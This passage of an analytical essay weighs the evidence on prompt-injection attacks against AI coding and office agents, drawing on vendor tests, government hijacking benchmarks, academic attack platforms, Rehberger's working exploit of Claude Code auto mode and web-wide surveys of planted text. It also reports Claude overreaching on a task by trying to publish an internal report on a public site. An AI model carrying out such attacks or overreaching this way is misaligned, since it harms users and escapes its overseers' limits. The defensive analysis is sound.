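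Users had also chosen their own modes, because auto mode wasn't yet the default. Those who switched to it may have been more experienced, or may have kept manual mode for riskier work, and either would make auto mode look safer than it is. But auto mode sessions may have been longer, since it's easier to leave an agent running in that mode. More can go wrong in a longer session, so a per-session comparison could understate auto mode's advantage.

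Even a perfect version of this comparison would provide little evidence about injection. Anthropic counted harmful actions whatever their cause, and its three examples of actions that auto mode stopped inside the company all involve Claude overreaching on a legitimate task. In one, Claude tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after the upload to an internal drive failed.

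## What outside evaluations can and cannot show

Anthropic, the main source of evidence about permission modes, sells one of the agents it measured. An outside test is usually more convincing, but outside testers can still depend on the developer. It helps to know who paid for the test, who chose the attacks, what access the tester had, whether the developer saw the test cases beforehand, and who decided what to publish.

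### Who pays, who attacks and who publishes

The table gives the usual arrangement for five kinds of outside evaluation. Individual tests can differ.

| Kind of evaluation | Who pays | Who chooses the attacks | What the tester can reach | Does the developer see the cases first? | Who decides on publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioned test | The developer | The testing firm | Whatever the contract allows | Not if the firm holds them back | Often the developer |
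| Joint competition | The organisers and their partners | The participants | Live models, under hidden names | It may help design the scenarios, but not the attacks | The organisers and their partners |
| Government institute | The public | Government staff | Public interfaces, downloaded models or special access | Not if the benchmark is private | The government |
| Academic benchmark | Universities, grants and sometimes companies | The researchers | Products and models open to anyone | No, but it can train on them after release | The researchers |
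| Unsponsored researcher | The researcher | The researcher | The product on sale | Often, because researchers report flaws privately before publishing | The researcher |

By these criteria, the Trajectory Labs test of auto mode did better on unseen cases than on publication.

Control over publication can matter as much as funding. Suppose an agent has a one in four chance of completing any given test without a successful attack. A developer that commissions four such tests and publishes only the best result has a 68% chance (1 − 0.75⁴) of being able to report zero successful attacks. Nothing suggests that Anthropic did this, but readers could rule it out more easily if testing firms were free to publish all their results.

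Unsponsored researchers have the opposite bias. A researcher who fails to break nine products and then breaks a tenth will probably write about the tenth. Their reports are good evidence that a weakness exists, but they can't reliably show how common such weaknesses are.

### Testing, repair and retesting

Anthropic's two-week pilot with Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, shows how an outside tester can help improve a defence as well as grade it. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions to see which ones auto mode's classifier would miss. The attacks covered data theft, safety-related threats and a broad range of other failures. Apollo then gave Anthropic recommendations and a set of successful attacks.

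Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more information about what it was protecting, such as whether a code repository was public. Apollo then tested the classifier on a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never had access to. The classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across the shared and unseen sets together, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

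That pooled figure includes attacks Anthropic had been able to study, so the results on unseen attacks matter more. Anthropic doesn't give separate miss rates for those. If the classifier had originally missed 12% of the unseen attacks too, its new miss rate on them would be about 0.12 × 0.5 + 0.88 × 0.02, or 7.8%. This is close to 7%, which suggests that the repair did more than block the attacks Apollo had shared.

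Apollo built its attacks to find the classifier's weak points, and Anthropic says they were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, so the 7% doesn't apply to ordinary traffic. It also isn't an attack success rate, and neither are the results of the study with paid testers.

The classifier's miss rate varies greatly with the actions it judges. It was 11% in that study and 17% for the overreaching actions in Anthropic's March tests. An independent test from April 2026 found a rate of 81%, but it used ambiguous tasks with no attacker, so it measured something different from Anthropic's 17%.

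### Government tests of agent hijacking

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls indirect prompt injection "agent hijacking." It published its most recent results in July 2026 in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, which covers an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

CAISI used a private benchmark called HijackEval, in which an agent works in a simulated office with invented emails, calendar events and documents. CAISI began with 31 publicly available attacks, four malicious goals and three places to plant the text. For each model, goal and place, it found the most effective attack on one set of scenarios and then tested that attack on another set. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

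CAISI then used an automated attacker that searches for attacks tailored to each model, running it five times with one goal and one place to plant the text. GLM-5.2 seemed to withstand more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. Testing with only the public attacks would have made it look as safe as a model can be.

The comparison is partly between products, because CAISI tested the closed models with their companies' extra safeguards on and the open-weight models without any. That is reasonable because it matches what the public gets in each case, but it doesn't isolate the models' own resistance. CAISI also ran its agentic tests in a generic agent framework rather than in Claude Code or Codex, so the results don't apply to auto mode. It doesn't state how many scenarios produced GLM-5.2's result of zero, so no one can calculate an upper bound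 like the one for the Trajectory Labs test.

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that the institute also contributed to the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena's methods of analysis and will receive the participants' attack strategies, which it plans to use in its own tests. A government institute can therefore learn from a competition that model developers helped design, without sharing its private benchmark with them.

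An older comparison, from September 2025, tested three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents built on the most secure of the three were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on leading American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details.

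The announcement gives this ratio without the underlying rates, so 12 times could mean 12% against 1% or 96% against 8%. CAISI has no product to sell, but it wasn't disinterested. A White House plan had directed it to evaluate Chinese models, and the Commerce Secretary introduced the results by saying that "American AI dominates". This doesn't make the measurements wrong, but it is a reason to want the raw numbers.

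CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from January 2025, describes the earliest of these tests, in which attackers from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) targeted an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model that had done well on the AgentDojo benchmark. The attackers developed new attacks on a random selection of the benchmark's office tasks and then tried them on the remaining tasks. The strongest existing attack had succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's travel, banking and Slack environments, which the attackers had not designed them for.

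CAISI then repeated attacks with five goals 25 times each, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. It warned against relying on such averages because they give every goal equal weight, even though one of the five was to send a harmless email and another was to steal and delete the user's files and demand a ransom.

"Held out" meant different things in the CAISI and Apollo exercises. CAISI withheld the final tasks from the attackers to check that the attacks didn't depend on the details of one task, while Apollo withheld its second set from the developer to check that the repair didn't depend on having seen the attacks.

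UK AISI has helped with other organisations' tests, but its blog lists no hijacking evaluation of its own from January to late October 2026. Its published work on agents that year mostly covered their hacking ability and cases where they exceed their instructions without being hijacked. Anthropic and OpenAI take part voluntarily in some of its security work, so even a government tester may need a developer's goodwill for some kinds of access.

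### Why academic benchmarks report higher rates

The same products can look much worse on academic benchmarks. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) reported that attacks succeeded just over 25% of the time against Claude Code, the most robust agent they tested. When the attacker was a third party, agents built with Google's development kit did worst, with attacks succeeding 55.7% of the time.

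The researchers come from several universities and Virtue AI, an AI security company. They simulated more than 50 environments, including imitations of Gmail, PayPal and Slack, and built an automated attacker with over 200 strategies. The attacker refined its attempts against a stand-in agent, and software then checked the state of the environment for signs of success, such as an unauthorised payment. The project took 17 specialists more than 16,000 hours over 20 months and cost $120,000 in model usage.

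This doesn't contradict the 0% that Trajectory Labs measured, because the two tests differ in several ways. Chen and colleagues let the attacker tamper with the agent's tools and its skills, which are sets of instructions the agent loads for particular jobs. These attacks succeeded more often than text planted in the environment, but someone who can only email the user can't carry them out. The benchmark also consists of attacks chosen because they worked on the stand-in agent, which raises the success rate, much as selecting attacks did in the Arena. The models tested included Claude Sonnet 4.5, which dates from 2025.

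The 25% figure is still a useful warning about what a well-resourced attacker might do to an agent that installs tools or skills from strangers.

### Zero successes and a working attack

Anthropic published the Trajectory Labs result on 7 August 2026. On 26 August, Johann Rehberger, who writes as wunderwuzzi, reported that he had got Claude Code with Opus 5 in auto mode to run an attacker's code. He reported that one attack worked in three of five runs, and that two versions of another worked in three of five and four of five runs.

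Crosley points out in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that Rehberger's successful attack wasn't among the 72 scenarios Trajectory Labs tested, so both results can be true, although many readers took the attack as a refutation of the 0%. That figure is a rate over a fixed sample of attacks and doesn't rule out a successful attack outside the sample.

If Trajectory Labs had included his attack as a 73rd scenario and it had worked against Opus 5 in six of ten attempts, the attack success rate would have risen from 0% to 6 in 730, or 0.8%. That would still look low, but an attacker needs only one attack that works, and anyone who knew this one could use it repeatedly in that scenario.

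Rehberger's figures can't replace the 0%, though, and he cautions that they aren't a general attack success rate. Three successes in five runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Even a precise rate would apply only to that attack, and it wouldn't show how often Claude Code users encounter anything like it.

Anthropic closed Rehberger's report without treating it as a vulnerability. According to Crosley, Anthropic said that auto mode is a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee, and that the real boundary is operating-system isolation combined with network access control. Rehberger found this hard to reconcile with the publicity for the 0%. Crosley thinks the reply was honest and that the mistake was marketing the 0% as a property of the product.

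Crosley's reading is more persuasive. A classifier can catch more dangerous commands than most people do even if a determined attacker can still get past it. But a company that announces that "no attack succeeded" should expect readers to remember that claim and forget the caveat about remaining risk.

### Whether it counted as prompt injection

Willison first presented Rehberger's attack as undermining Anthropic's claims about prompt injection. A reader objected that Claude had never followed malicious instructions from the attacker's website, and Willison agreed on 30 August. He now calls it a "confused environment attack", in which the agent's surroundings lead to the harm.

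In ten of Rehberger's 15 runs, the user's computer ran the attacker's code. Whether these runs count as successful injections depends on the definition. All ten count if it is enough that material from a stranger makes the agent act against its user's wishes, but none do if the model has to obey a planted instruction.

A narrow definition would also exclude some attacks that Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian describe, in which the planted text contains a false statement but no instruction. A developer who used the narrow definition could report progress while attackers moved to methods that the test doesn't count. But the broad definition combines failures that need different fixes. Training a model to ignore planted commands won't help against an attack that contains none, whereas a sandbox limits the damage in both cases. The simplest solution is to report a count under each definition.

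### What a sound report should disclose

These disputes would be easier to settle if evaluators always reported the versions tested, the permission mode and other safeguards, the number of attempts, the source of the attacks, the definition of success, who paid for the evaluation, and the raw counts.

Agents change quickly, so neither the 0% nor the ten successes apply exactly to what people use now. Trajectory Labs tested Claude Code 2.1.205 in July. Version 2.1.257, released on 1 September, stopped auto mode from automatically approving three kinds of action in most settings. According to Crosley, the release notes don't establish whether this change would have stopped Rehberger's attack.

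How a benchmark defines success can reverse its ranking of models. *CodeIPI*, a benchmark for coding agents in the open test collection Inspect Evals, has 45 bug-fixing tasks, 35 of which contain planted instructions. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini resisted 30 of the 35 injections, and Claude Sonnet 4 resisted 24. But Claude Sonnet 4 did better on the benchmark's main score, which also requires the agent to fix the bug, passing 34 of the 45 tasks to GPT-4o mini's 18. A weak model may lack the ability to complete the attacker's task as well as the user's, so resisting an injection doesn't necessarily mean that it recognized the attack.

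Those results date from 9 April 2026. Five days later Inspect Evals corrected the program that detects leaked secrets, which had not been checking the results of tool calls. The published table comes from the earlier version, so it may overstate how well the models resisted. Both models are old, but any benchmark can have this kind of error. Readers can allow for it only if evaluators report which version of the test produced each number.

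Raw counts should include discarded runs and the results without the defence. *Scoring Recovery-Time Agent Security* (2026), for example, reports that all 288 scheduled runs of Claude Code 2.1.330 with Claude Opus 5.5 counted towards the results. It also separates harmful actions that the agent proposed from those that took effect. The agent proposed none, even without the defence under study, so the paper concludes that these runs do not measure the defence's effectiveness, although a less careful report might have presented them as a 100% success.

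A large collection of attacks can also mislead, because it may contain one attack repeated many times, as Zorz (2026) warns in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*. Zorz also reports that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack. An evaluation should therefore report the number of distinct attacks as well as the number of attempts.

Finally, evaluators have to read the transcripts of what the agents did. CAISI recommends reviewing them for cheating, closing loopholes in the tasks and standardising what agents may do, so that results from different evaluators are comparable. Its advice is about evaluations in general, but transcripts are just as useful in tests of prompt injection, where they can show whether an agent recognised the planted text, ignored it or never opened the file that contained it.

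## Whether a small failure rate is enough

Evaluators can measure how often attacks succeed, but someone still has to decide what rate is acceptable. Claim (2), that no training or checking can make successful injections rare enough for serious use, depends on that decision. The acceptable rate depends on how many attacks an agent faces and how much damage each successful one does.

### The comparison with scams

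In December 2025, OpenAI wrote that a full solution was unlikely and compared prompt injection to "scams and social engineering on the web". People lose money to online scams every day, yet most still bank online because banks and email providers keep the losses bearable. Google takes a similar view of the agents in its office software. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that injection isn't the kind of technical problem "you 'solve' and move on".

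The Decoder called OpenAI's comparison of prompt injection to scams misleading. It argued that scams exploit human weaknesses such as trust and time pressure, which people can learn to resist, while injection exploits a flaw in the model that the developer has to fix. It saw OpenAI as shifting responsibility onto users, or at least suggesting that it is acceptable for agents to fall for scams because people do. It concluded that using agents for banking or confidential documents is hard to justify until someone fixes the flaw.

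The objection is right about responsibility, because a bank customer can learn to distrust a caller who asks for a password, but a user can't retrain a model. The difference in mechanism matters less, since someone who loses $1,000 is no better off if the weakness was human. The Decoder also supported its conclusion by writing that targeted attacks succeed against Claude Opus 4.5 more than three times out of ten, but that was the share that succeeded within ten attempts. The rate for a single attempt was 4.7%, and newer models do much better.

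People often fail too. In Anthropic's study of permission prompts, paid testers approved 86% of clearly dangerous commands. An agent that attackers can sometimes fool may therefore still be better than the person who would otherwise do the job.

But a fraudulent email that fools one accountant may not fool the next, whereas copies of the same model tend to react similarly to the same text. This similarity also helps the developer, who can retrain every copy at once, while a bank can't retrain all its customers in a week. OpenAI says it can use techniques observed in real attacks on its products to train its defences.

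### An illustrative calculation

Suppose an agent service reads 10 million outside documents a day. One in 10,000 is hostile, and 0.2% of attacks succeed. These numbers are only illustrative, though 0.2% is close to OpenAI's own test result for GPT-6 Astra. The expected number of successful attacks per day is

10,000,000 × 1/10,000 × 0.002 = 2

Each document has only a one in 5 million chance of leading to a successful attack, but the service has about 730 successful attacks a year. To see whether the service can afford them, suppose it earns one cent per document, or $100,000 a day.

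| What a successful attack does | Average cost | Expected loss per day | Loss as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books an unwanted phone call | $10 | $20 | 0.02% |
| Gets a false invoice paid | $5,000 | $10,000 | 10% |
| Steals a company's customer records | $1 million | $2 million | 2,000% |

The service could ignore the phone calls. It might refund the false invoices and raise its prices. The stolen records would bankrupt it.

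To keep losses from stolen records to 1% of revenue, the service would need an attack success rate of one in a million. That rate would be hard to confirm. Even if attempts were independent, testers would need to see about 3 million failed attacks in a row to be 95% confident of it, which is about 11 times the number of attempts in the whole Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. Reducing the loss from each successful attack is more practical, for example by designing the system so that the agent can't access the records.

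Revenue is also a crude standard because the service and its users bear different losses. A refund makes up for a false payment but can't make a leaked medical file private again.

### Why the rate might not stay low

The calculation assumes that 0.2% is a fixed property of the model, but it is an average over the attacks people send. If one attack in 300 works 60% of the time and the rest never work, the average is 0.2%. If attackers find the one that works and all 1,000 hostile documents the next day are copies of it, about 600 will succeed instead of two, even though the model hasn't changed.

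An attacker can also choose when to strike. In *I'm Worried About a Prompt Injection Worm* (August 2026), Miessler described a hypothetical attacker who spends months or years listing email addresses and other places where agents might read incoming text. Once enough people have connected agents to their mail, the attacker releases a worm, an attack that spreads from one victim to the next. The scenario is speculative, but it shows how an average can mislead. A service could go months without a successful attack and then suffer thousands in one morning, before the developer had time to respond.

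Repeated attempts also help an attacker, although hundreds of strange emails to one user would attract attention. Attacks on this scale aren't unique to agents, since scammers send the same message to millions of people, but a scammer's message has to fool each person separately.

### How much planted text there is

The share of documents that contain prompt injections matters as much as the attack success rate, and two research teams have tried to measure that share on the public web.

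In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang searched 1.2 billion web addresses for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. The addresses made up about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. After checking the matches to exclude tutorials and news articles about prompt injection, they confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. The sites' own operators had written about 81% of the injections.

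Most of the injections weren't attempts at theft. The researchers added results from two search engines for internet-connected servers, bringing the total to 15,387 injections. They then sorted the injections by purpose, sometimes assigning more than one to the same injection. They counted 8,894 meant to disrupt an AI system, mostly by making it produce garbage. Another 4,093 were meant to protect personal data or copyright, 3,096 to expose bots, and 1,521 to improve the reputation of a product, website or job applicant. Only 13 were meant to extract confidential information, and nine of those targeted only the developer's instructions to the model.

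The planted text was also fairly ineffective. Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised web pages. When the models received a page as plain text, they followed the injections in up to 8% of trials, and smaller models did so most often. When the input kept the page's structure, such as its headings and markup, the rate was 0.2% to 1.1%.

Google reported similar findings in April 2026. It searched several editions of the same archive for suspicious phrases, used Gemini to classify the matches, and had people review the results. Most of the injections were pranks, attempts to promote a business, guidance for AI summaries, or attempts to keep agents away. Google found a few meant to steal data or delete a user's files, but these were crude, and many looked like experiments. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google didn't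 publish the underlying counts, so the increase may represent only a few pages.

Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* covered Google's results and similar ones from the security firm Forcepoint, and described the web as "slowly but surely filling up" with traps. At one page in 124,000, these traps are still rare.

But these studies probably miss the most dangerous attacks. Both teams searched for known phrases, which an attack written as social engineering may not contain. Neither team examined private email, where an attacker can write directly to a chosen victim. The web figures are therefore better evidence about an agent that browses at random than about one that manages a finance director's inbox.

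Security vendors see some private traffic, but their counts are harder to interpret. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) states that detections of longer malicious payloads rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of observed prompts. The firm infers that many were indirect injections, because long payloads are more typical of attacks carried in outside content, but a user's jailbreak can also be long. Check Point also sells protection against such attacks, and it counted detections rather than successful attacks.

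The table puts these shares into the illustrative service, keeping the attack success rate at 0.2%.

| Share of documents that are hostile | Where the share comes from | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 120 million | Pages seeking confidential information, from Khodayari and colleagues | One every 16 years |
| 1 in 124,000 | All pages with injections in their Common Crawl sample | One every 6 days |
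| 1 in 10,000 | The original example | 2 a day |
| 1 in 100 | Roughly Check Point Research's figure for May | 200 a day |

The first share is an upper limit, because the researchers found ten such pages across all their sources, not only in the 1.2 billion addresses. At that share, the service could afford successful attacks that cost $1 million each, because its losses would average about $170 a day. At the last share, successful attacks that cost $5,000 each would lose the service $1 million a day, ten times its revenue. Uncertainty about how many attacks arrive therefore matters far more here than the difference between one leading model and another.

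### Confirmed harm

Most of the famous cases are demonstrations. The agent that sent a resignation letter to a chief executive did so only in OpenAI's tests, and Willison's list of 14 vulnerable products covers flaws that researchers reported rather than actual thefts.

*Clinejection* (Willison, 2026) describes a real incident that became public in early 2026, in which an attack that began with a prompt injection compromised production releases of Cline, a coding agent. Users install these releases, so such an attack can reach people whose own agents never read the planted text.

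The year's biggest theft involving an AI tool is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the account in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding* (Landymore, 2026) doesn't describe an indirect prompt injection. Hackers stole nearly $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and the company's investigation found that they had hijacked an internal AI tool. According to Landymore, the break-in began in June, when an employee clicked a malicious advertisement and downloaded a tampered copy of a programming tool. Binance replaced the employee's device, but the hackers had learned who worked on its wallet team. In September they used sham job interviews to get another engineer to install an "assignment" that contained malicious code, and from October they used that engineer's computer to exploit the AI tool. If anything, the theft supports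 OpenAI's side of the argument, because the attackers got in by fooling people.

Confirmed cases are presumably only some of the real ones. In the Arena, many successful attacks left no sign in the agent's reply, and a company that discovers an injection may not announce it. Still, damage on the scale of the Binance theft would be hard to hide.

### The disaster that Willison predicted

In January 2026, Willison predicted that coding agents would have a "Challenger disaster" within a year, referring to the space shuttle that broke apart in 1986 after NASA had grown used to flying with a known fault. Rehberger had applied the same idea to AI in an essay that Willison (2025) discussed in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. When people run agents unsafely and nothing bad happens, they conclude that doing so is safe. The worst case Willison could imagine was a worm that infects programmers'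 computers and adds itself to the software packages they publish.

Willison admitted in *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends* (Willison, 2026) that he made a prediction like this every six months and that it never came true. In August he wrote that he would "dearly like to be proved wrong". By late September he judged in *2026 in LLMs (so far)* (Willison, 2026) that the disaster he had in mind, in which hijacked coding agents cause real economic damage, "hasn't really played out". He had written about Cline six months earlier, so he evidently didn't think that incident qualified.

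On a podcast recorded in mid-November, Willison, who named prompt injection, discussed a topic he lists as "The Challenger disaster that didn't happen" (*Lenny's Podcast*, 2026). The host, Rachitsky, goes further in his summary, *Coding is solved—now what do we do?* (2026), writing that Willison now thinks prompt injection may be solved, which he had thought impossible.

The failed forecast is some evidence that the risk was lower than Willison feared, but one year without a disaster can't establish much. If such disasters happened once every two years on average, about 60% of years would pass without one. And if criminals haven't tried very hard yet, the lack of a disaster is poor evidence of how well the defences would hold. Google suggests that criminals consider whether an attack is worthwhile, and that injection used to look difficult and unreliable, partly because hijacked AI systems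 often failed to carry out the attacker's task. Google expects this to change as agents become more capable and attackers automate their own work.

### Highly sensitive uses

Florian Tramèr, a computer scientist at ETH Zürich who works on language models and security, was more cautious. He told MIT Technology Review in July 2026 that the combination of training and monitoring "works pretty well in that leading models are much harder to prompt-inject now", but that "it's not clear this will be sufficient for highly sensitive cases". Both statements fit the calculation, in which a failure rate that is trivial for phone calls is ruinous for customer records.

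Ye, whose work on role confusion prompted the article, goes further and thinks organisations should assume that anything an agent does could be unsafe. He expects a "huge economic incentive" for injections.

Some companies that sell to banks already design their products on the assumption that some injections will succeed. Mick McNeil runs Deliverance AI, a London startup whose software controls agents at banks and other regulated firms. "No vendor can honestly promise to catch every injection," he says in Constantin (2026), *Deliverance AI says banks stay accountable when their AI agents fail*. His company's agents can reach only the tools and data that an administrator has approved, and he says that in practice the agents make recommendations and people approve anything significant.

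Requiring approval only for significant steps should reduce reviewers' fatigue somewhat. But a bank that relies on approval would still need reviewers much more careful than the testers in Anthropic's study, or limits that apply even when a reviewer makes a mistake.
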